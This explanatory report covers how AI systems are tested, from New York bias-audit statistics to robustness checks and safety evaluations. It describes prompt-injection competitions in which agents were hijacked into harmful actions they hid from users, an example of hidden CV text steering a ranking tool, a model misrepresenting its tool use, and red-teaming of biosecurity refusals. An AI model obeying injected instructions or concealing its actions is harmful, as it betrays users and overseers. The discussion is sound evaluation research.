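Auditors normally use records of real candidates and may combine records from several employers. An employer can rely on a combined audit only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Auditors may use invented test data only when there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit.

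Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) note in *Local Law 144* that the city only requires the ratio to be calculated and sets no threshold, so an employer with a ratio below 0.80 can still comply with Local Law 144. Many people treat 0.80 as the pass mark because of the "four-fifths rule" in federal guidelines from 1978.

### How much a ratio of 0.80 proves

Suppose the CV-ranking tool selects 100 of 400 men and 80 of 400 women. The selection rates are 25% and 20%, so the impact ratio is 0.80. Some of that gap could be chance, since another 800 applicants would have produced slightly different rates.

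A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the ratio. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is √(1/100 − 1/400 + 1/80 − 1/400), or about 0.13. Multiplying that by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of about 1.30. Dividing 0.80 by this factor gives the lower end of the 95% interval, 0.62, and multiplying 0.80 by it gives the upper end, 1.04. The table gives the intervals for smaller and larger groups with the same selection rates.

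| Applicants in each group | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.35 to 1.82 |
| 400 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.62 to 1.04 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.87 |

With 40 people in each group, the result is compatible with a tool that selects women about a third as often as men, and also with one that selects them almost twice as often. A sample of 400 in each group rules out those extremes but doesn't quite rule out equal selection rates. Only the largest sample clearly shows a difference, and even then the true ratio could be above or below 0.80.

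Federal practice deals with this by adding a second condition. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes the test that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) uses for "adverse impact". The ratio of the two selection rates must be below 0.8, and the difference between them must be at least 1.96 times its standard error. For the 400 men and 400 women, the difference is only 1.7 times its standard error. The earlier example of 200 men selected out of 1,000 and 70 women out of 500 meets both conditions, with a ratio of 0.70 and a difference of 2.9 standard errors.

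This second condition reduces false alarms but increases misses. If a tool really selects 25% of men and 20% of women, an auditor needs about 1,100 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many employers will never have that many for one job, so an inconclusive result is only weak evidence that the tool is fair. New York's required summary includes the number of applicants in each group, so a reader who knows some statistics can calculate the interval. The rule doesn't require employers to publish the interval, though doing so would take almost no extra work.

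### Equal at the median, unequal at the top

The above-median rule has a different weakness, which more data would not fix. Employers rarely interview half of their applicants. If they interview only the highest scorers, the share of each group that scores above the median may be a poor measure of that group's chance of getting an interview.

Filippi and colleagues, who work for the auditing firm Holistic AI, show this with two groups that have the same average score, 50, but different spreads. Suppose the ranking tool scores 400 men and 400 women, with a standard deviation of 14 points for the men and 6 for the women. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, roughly this many men and women score above each cut-off:

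| Cut-off score | Men above it | Women above it | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 305 | 381 | 0.80 |
| 50 (the median) | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 95 | 19 | 0.20 |

The city's calculation uses only the middle row and gives a perfect 1.00. An employer that interviews everyone scoring above 60 would see 95 men and 19 women. With a cut-off of 40, the men would be at a disadvantage.

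Filippi and colleagues also tested the rule on 77,460 real candidates, whom a recruitment company had scored with ten models and a fixed cut-off of 50 out of 100. They checked each model for gender and ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In four of them, the median and the company's cut-off gave different answers about whether some group's ratio was below 0.80. The median failed to show a low ratio in three of the four and wrongly showed one in the other. In one of the three, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the real cut-off. In another, the difference was small, with 0.800 at the median and 0.786 at the real cut-off. The problem therefore occurs in practice, though less dramatically than in the invented example.

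DCWP originally proposed comparing average scores, which Filippi and colleagues found even less sensitive. They suggest averaging the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which a group passes. If the employer already knows its cut-off, they recommend measuring the impact ratio at that point, which seems the obvious improvement to New York's rule.

### Good averages can hide bad jobs

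Combining data from several employers gives an auditor a larger sample, but it can hide discrimination. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for an engineering job, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for a clerical job. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.60 for each job, but when the jobs are combined, both rates are 40% and the ratio is 1.00.

Bommasani and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in data from pymetrics, a company whose software assesses applicants by how they play online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions combined, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Every racial group's ratio was above 0.80.

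The researchers then separately checked each position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could check, and about 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and about 15%. If the software had recommended the affected groups at the same rate as the most successful group in each of these positions, it would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants.

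Testing hundreds of positions will show apparent adverse impact in some of them by chance, so the researchers corrected for this. Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants would have been 17.6%. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain the finding, although it remains unknown whether any employer could have justified the difference.

New York's official example combines data from several employers in the way that Bommasani and colleagues criticise. They recommend measuring each position separately, but this worsens the small-sample problem. A sensible rule would therefore require both combined and per-position figures, and caution in interpreting results for positions with little data.

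An audit of one employer also can't show the effect of many employers using the same vendor. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation from pymetrics, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. Each position could have an acceptable impact ratio even if the same people were repeatedly turned away.

### Applicants missing from the data

An auditor can calculate a ratio only for people whose group is known. New York makes employers report how many people were left out because their group was unknown, but doesn't limit the number. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for about 60% of applicants.

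Missing data would do little harm if the tool selected people who withheld their race at the same rate as those who stated it, but an auditor can't check that. Suppose 40% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants state their race, and the tool selects 25% of each group among them. Among the other 60%, it selects 25% of white applicants but only 15% of Black applicants. The audit would show a ratio of Black to white selection rates of 1.00, when the true figure is 0.76. An auditor could guess race from names and addresses, but wrong guesses mix the groups and tend to make a real gap look smaller.

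EU privacy law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things, which has discouraged companies from collecting it. Article 4a of the AI Act now makes an exception for bias checks. The special protection doesn't cover sex, so a vendor can compare men and women without the exception but probably needs it to compare ethnic groups.

The safeguards may make outside audits awkward. The original version of the AI Act's exception required strict access controls and did not let other parties see the data, so an outside auditor might have to work within the provider's own systems or have the provider run the calculations. Applicants also don't have to state their ethnicity, and companies don't have to ask, so the data for a European audit could have as many gaps as the pymetrics data.

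Bias audits also leave out people who never applied. Suppose an advertising platform shows a job to 10,000 men and 2,000 women, and 5% of each group apply. If the tool selects 20% of both the 500 men and the 100 women, its impact ratio is 1.00, but the recruiter sees 100 men and 20 women. This can happen without the employer intending it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Imana and colleagues in which a platform's ad delivery reproduced gender differences between occupations, regardless of how the advertisers targeted the ads.

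*Applied and Filtered* audits a public employment agency, following candidates through several stages of recruitment instead of testing one tool. This kind of audit can show where a group falls behind, for instance in an interview after a fair screening tool. It requires linked records from every stage, which an outside auditor of a single vendor usually won't have.

### Few postings and weak enforcement

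Even a well-designed audit can't find discrimination if employers don't carry it out. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required postings, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other employers may still have complied with the law. The city's definition covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the ranking tool's score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion seems to be exempt. Each employer decides for itself whether it is exempt, so an outsider who finds no posting can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

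In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public postings.

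The 17 violations are potential, not confirmed, and one company may account for several. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified employers with published audits. The comparison shows that DCWP missed problems in audits it could read, but it doesn't cover employers that published none.

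DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those other employers, and complaints often didn't reach it. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 information line, and 75% went to the wrong place. Operators told one caller to complain to the employer. DCWP had received few complaints by June 2025. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

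After the Comptroller's report, DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, use the city technology office's experts and monitor whether employers renew their audits. But it said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

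The agency became more active in 2026. It has more money and staff, a new research division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to head consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so stricter enforcement could quickly become expensive for employers. The test is unlikely to change soon. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists planned rules on many subjects, including hidden fees and subscriptions, but none on bias audits.

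The federal government is moving away from the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. The Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that the guidelines' approach to unequal outcomes conflicts with the main federal law on job discrimination. The government's personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations, according to the law firm NT Lakis. Another firm, Ogletree, reports that the EEOC also planned to rescind parts of them, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. New York's rule defines its own calculations, so the audits can presumably continue, but an employer may worry less about a ratio below 0.80.

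Other states have been slow to adopt the audit requirement. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify people about automated tools but not to audit the tools. Courts may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing in a discrimination case. Illinois prohibits AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect and bans using zip codes as a stand-in for race or other protected traits, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

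### Tests that change one detail at a time

Impact ratios show differences in results but not their cause. Other methods can give better evidence of the cause, and some don't need data on real applicants.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | Results and group membership of real applicants | Unequal results, whatever the cause | Small gaps in small samples; people who never applied |
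| Paired applications | Permission to submit many invented CVs | The effect of a name or other detail when all else is equal | Bias through details that the tester didn't vary |
| Counterfactual test of one decision | One real application and the same version of the tool | Whether a changed detail would have changed that result | Patterns across applicants |
| Inspection of internals | The model's weights or training records | Whether the model infers and uses race or sex | What the employer does with the score |

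In a paired-application test, the tester submits the same CV under different names and compares the responses. Researchers used versions of this method on human recruiters long before AI. In the largest such study, Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions, as Bommasani and colleagues recount. With a language model, a tester can submit thousands of pairs in an afternoon without wasting any recruiter's time.

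*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which models scored about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. These differences changed the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. An ordinary bias audit could easily miss a gap of this size. If a tool selected 25% of one group and 23% of another, an impact ratio of 0.92, an auditor would need about 7,100 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

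The results of a bias audit can depend heavily on the prompt. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that instructions against bias seemed to work when the prompts were simple. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. In these tests the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Newer models may behave differently, but the experiment is a good reason to test a tool with the prompts and hiring criteria that the employer will use.

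Paired tests have a serious weakness, which is that they can miss discrimination based on anything the tester doesn't vary. The pymetrics software assessed game play and never used a name, so swapping names would have made no difference, even though some positions had adverse impact. CVs also contain signals less obvious than a name, such as a college, a career break or a sport that mostly women play, and a tester can vary these only after thinking of them.

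A counterfactual test applies the same idea to one real decision. If the ranking tool rejected a woman with a score of 61 when the cut-off was 62, a tester could change the name on her CV to a man's name and run it again. A score of 64 would be strong evidence that the name mattered, if the tool normally gives the same CV the same score. Some language models give different scores from one run to the next, so the tester may have to run both CVs many times. The vendor must also have kept the version of the tool that made the decision. This test suits an individual complaint, but one unchanged score doesn't show that the tool is free of discrimination.

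A tester with access to a model's internals can look for bias that doesn't depend on names. Karvonen and Marks found patterns in models' internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models assessed candidates. This usually reduced the race and gender gaps to below one percentage point, and always to below 2.5. It worked even when the models had to infer race from details such as a college, so the method can reveal a hidden influence and help correct it. However, a vendor that rents its model from another company often can't give an auditor this access.

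Auditors who can inspect a model's internals still need to check its results. In a study funded by pymetrics, outside researchers inspected seven of the company's models and confirmed that it had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues examined real applicants and still found adverse impact at some positions. The seven models may not have been the ones that produced it, or the applicants may have differed from the people in the training data. Either way, those employers could not have learned from an inspection before use how their own applicants would fare.

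## Whether robustness checks predict failures in use

A robustness check may not predict how a system will behave with real users. A tester counts failures on selected inputs and hopes the result will hold for future users. The right check depends on what might make the system fail.

| Source of failure | What the tester does | Usual measure | Example for the CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| New places or times | Runs the finished system on records from another site or a later period, then compares its outputs with what happened | Accuracy there, set against accuracy on the developer's data | CVs from an employer in another country |
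| Degraded or rare inputs | Repeats a normal test with faults or odd inputs added | Accuracy under stress divided by normal accuracy | Bad scans and missing dates |
| Hostile inputs | Tries to make the system misbehave, or pays others to try | Successful attempts divided by all attempts | Hidden text telling the model to rank an applicant first |

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test an AI system and the data the system receives in use.

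### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Medicine has the best record of comparing AI systems' test results with their performance in use, because hospitals eventually find out which patients were ill. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of hospital software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The AUC is the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, which they reported in 2021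 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients, according to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute.

Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which is too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

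Epic released a second version in 2022, which each health system can tune on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own tests of the new version had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its figures largely held up. However, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

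Even the better model needed different alert thresholds at different sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more patients. Most alerts were false at every site. Out of 1,000 Michigan patients in the analysis, about 41 had sepsis. The model flagged 25 of them, along with about 163 patients who didn't have it.

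Scoring rules can affect a model's measured performance as much as the choice of hospital does. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. This removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and counting them as missed would cut the share caught from 60% to about 42%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports two AUCs for the same model, 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began and 0.62 counting every prediction separately.

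A provider that has to report "accuracy" could choose whichever number looks best. A protocol should therefore define the outcome, the exclusions and the unit of counting before anyone sees the results.

### Faults and reworded requests

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes checks on how AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using other software, handle degraded inputs. The tester measures how many tasks the agent completes normally, then repeats the tasks with one thing changed. The other software may time out or return errors, the data may arrive with reordered fields or new date formats, or the instructions may be reworded without changing the request. Each score is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the normal rate, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks normally and 60 when the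 other software times out scores 0.75.

This ratio can mislead on its own. An agent that completes 20 of 100 tasks under both conditions scores a perfect 1.00, although it is much less useful than the first agent. Publishing both success rates would solve this.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over about two years, on two sets of tasks. Over that period, models became much better at the tasks but only slightly more reliable. Reliability here includes robustness, giving consistent results, and indicating when an answer is likely to be wrong. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that a more capable version needs less robustness testing. The overall score leaves out harmful actions, because an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

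Scores from different testers may not be comparable. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that agents' rankings can change with the tasks sampled, their mix of difficulty and the choice of judge.

A harder problem is that the tester has to think of a fault before testing for it, and nobody has a full list of the ways people lay out a CV or word a request.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

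Some failures are so rare that a test may not produce any. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 0.05 when p is about 3/n, so a tester who has seen no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Passing 3,000 trials without a failure suggests that a system fails at most once in 1,000 trials, because a system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. But a popular system might be used a million times a day, and at a rate of 1 in 1,000 it would fail 1,000 times a day.

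| Trials with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Average failures per day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Up to 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Up to 1 |

A thousand failures a day may be tolerable if they are badly formatted answers, but not if they are wrong drug doses. A single failure during testing weakens the claim a test can support but doesn't make the test useless. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630, and the tester would need around 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

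Self-driving cars show how quickly the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and a developer would need 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars do no worse, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety*, the 2016 RAND report that the figure comes from, that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety.

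The trials also have to be independent. A tester could reach 3,000 by taking 30 CVs and making 100 slightly different copies of each. If the tool's failures depend mostly on the person's career history, this is closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the limit is about 1 in 10.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each question was to produce a bad answer, rather than only counting bad answers, so even a question with a tiny chance of one provided information. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added questions, and they used the trend to forecast failures at up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. This reduces the testing needed to estimate large-scale risks, but only if the trend continues beyond the test.

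### When real inputs differ from test inputs

The 3/n limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose the CV-ranking tool handles 3,000 typed CVs without a mistake, but 5% of the CVs it receives in use are scans, and it misreads one scan in ten. Its real failure rate is 5 in 1,000, five times the limit of 1 in 1,000. At a million CVs a day, that is 5,000 mistakes daily. Testing more typed CVs would make the tester more confident without making the estimate more accurate.

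One remedy is to test on recent inputs from real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes such a method. The researchers take conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the unreleased model write a new one. An automatic grader counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about using tools. After release, the researchers count the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations and compare the results.

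OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast of how often a model would misbehave was wrong by a factor of 1.5. In 13 comparable cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulating deployment correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, got seven right.

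For GPT-5.4, the model for which Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts in advance, assuming that nothing would change was about as accurate overall as their forecasts. Their worst forecast was for how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to imperfect copies of the software around the model, and less to changes in what users asked. Better engineering can fix the copies, which is encouraging, but the old and new conversations were only months apart, so users' requests had little time to change.

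OpenAI was also testing its own models with its own grader, on conversations that excluded business customers and attached files. The method can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, a rate that would still produce about five failures a day in a system handling a million messages a day.

Outside testers don't have a company's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried forecasting rates of misbehaviour from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were typically within a factor of three of the real rates, which is surprisingly good for such old data. For misbehaviour linked to work as an agent, the errors were about 37 times larger. An independent evaluator with only public data could therefore make useful forecasts about ordinary chat, but much less useful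 ones about agent work, which is growing.

### Inputs chosen to cause failure

The 3/n rule doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random. If one input in a billion breaks a system, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. Testers therefore ask skilled people to attack the system and report how often they succeed.

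In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition with prizes in which 464 participants tried to hijack AI agents by putting instructions in material the agents read, such as emails and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. Participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

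These rates don't show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. The participants could see the whole conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so the researchers call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Companies have since released newer models, which may do better or worse.

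A low success rate per attempt can still be serious. If attempts were independent, an attacker facing a 0.5% success rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times, or about 3%. The organisers then measured the effect of repeated attempts by replaying a selection of the strongest attacks. These produced between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours with one try, depending on the model, and close to 100% with ten tries for most models.

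A testing mandate should therefore require developers to report the attack success rate along with the number of attempts and the attackers' skill and knowledge. It should also require testing with new attacks. Dziemian and colleagues point out that newer attacks have beaten defences that had a 0% attack success rate in earlier tests. A developer could pass a test that used the same attacks every year while its product became easier to break into.

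### Recalls of medical devices

Recalls allow a comparison across hundreds of products, whereas the sepsis studies follow only one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI-enabled medical devices through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It doesn't require a prospective trial on people.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall records. It found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval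 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a similar but less certain pattern among 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by their makers. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. After allowing for other differences, the researchers estimated that a typical device's chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, but the ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily. Problems with how people used the devices had one of the stronger links to recall, although that estimate was also imprecise. A test of the software alone could easily miss such problems.

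Neither study shows that compulsory clinical tests would prevent recalls. A company that pays for a trial may also be more careful in other ways. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure, because someone has to notice the fault first. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but had 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but their devices may also be in more hospitals, so more people can find faults.

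Still, the evidence favours testing devices on patients before wide use and suggests watching them especially closely in the first year. Lee and colleagues propose either requiring prospective tests or granting clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. Few makers run such tests now, as the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* indicates.

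### Trials in real conditions

A supervised trial can come between laboratory testing and ordinary use. In the safest kind, a silent trial, the system runs on real cases but nobody acts on its outputs. The four health systems in the sepsis study did this with Epic's old model, which kept calculating scores in the background after the new one took over the alerts. A silent trial measures accuracy on real inputs, but it can't show whether nurses will start ignoring alerts when most of them are false. Finding that out requires a live trial, preferably at a few sites where staff can step in.

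The EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets rules for trials of high-risk systems before they go on sale. The provider must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority, covering the trial's aims, methods, places, duration and monitoring. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. The provider must normally also register the trial. A trial can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must first give informed consent under the rules in *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

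Article 60 began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The July amendments by the European Parliament and Council extended it beyond the Annex III uses to AI in products such as medical devices, and allowed member states to set up similar schemes for machinery and some other products. Providers can also run trials in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled test environment supervised by a public authority. Every member state must have a sandbox running by August 2027.

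Article 60 permits trials but doesn't require them. Until the Annex III duties start in December 2027, the ranking tool's vendor can sell its product, so it has little reason to ask permission to run a trial first. After that date, a trial would be a good way to gather evidence for the conformity assessment.

A trial is better at providing realistic inputs than at catching rare failures. If the vendor tested its tool on 500 applicants a month for six months and found no failures, it would have 3,000 clean results and could claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The extension would lower that limit to 1 in 2,000. To show a much lower rate, the vendor would have to add laboratory tests, which are cheaper to repeat. Requiring consent may also skew the sample, since applicants with unusual careers might be more likely to refuse.

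The vendor would also need a way to recognise a failure. A hospital learns which patients had sepsis, but an employer rarely finds out whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job. Experienced recruiters could assess a random sample of all the applicants, including those with low scores, without seeing the tool's rankings. Their judgement isn't perfect, but without some such comparison the vendor could record only crashes and complaints during the trial.

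## Whether safety evaluations show what a model could do

A safety evaluation is meant to find the most harm that a determined person could do with a model, or that the model could do by itself, whereas a robustness check estimates how often a system fails at its ordinary job. A model passes a safety evaluation if it doesn't show a dangerous ability. The table lists the four main methods from cheapest to most expensive.

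| Method | What testers do | What a fail supports | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Put a list of questions to the model and mark the answers | The model has the knowledge, though people may be unable to use it | The danger is unlikely, if the questions are easier than the real task |
| Expert red-teaming | Spend days or weeks trying to get dangerous help or get past safeguards | The danger is real, because the experts have an example of it | These experts found nothing in the time they had |
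| Long agent tasks | Have the model work alone on projects that take people hours or days | The model can do long work unaided, at least where success is easy to check | The model couldn't do it with these tools and instructions |
| Randomised trial | Have two groups of people attempt the same tasks, one with the model and one without | The model helps people like the participants | Any help was too small for a trial of that size to detect |

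### Question sets

Once experts have written a set of questions, a computer can test every new model on them within hours. Question sets are best for ruling out a danger. A model that gets basic virology wrong is unlikely to guide a beginner through advanced laboratory work, so its developer can probably skip the expensive tests. A high score is harder to interpret, because textbooks contain much of the same knowledge and most people who own one still couldn't do the laboratory work.

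Questions also tend to end up on the internet and then in training data, so a model can score well from memory. One remedy is to ask about unpublished facts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a recent OpenAI test of this kind, Bio-Probe. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 and not yet shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis.

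Twenty-one results is a small sample. If there were one hypothesis per result and the model judged 15 correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from about 50% to 86%, so the model might do no better than a coin toss. Additional secret questions would narrow that range, but experts have to supply them, and testers can rely on each one only until it leaks.

### Expert red-teaming

Red-teaming means having skilled people attack a model or try to get dangerous help from it. A failure can settle whether the model is dangerous, since a working exploit shows this without any debate over what score counts as dangerous. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led testing, the model found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits.

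Experts also test safeguards. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening when its separate filters were off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the gap was in the model's own refusals. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

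This is good evidence that outside testing can improve a model before release. It is weaker evidence that no gaps remain, because the testers had only a week with the updated version and attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is in use.

### Long tasks done by agents

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives them software tasks and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the results:

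p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 0.5. Suppose halving a task's length doubles the odds of success. A model with an eight-hour horizon would then have odds of 2 to 1 on a four-hour task and 4 to 1, or 80%, on a two-hour task. An employer would care more about the 80% figure, but a criminal who can keep trying might be happy with 50%, since three independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success.

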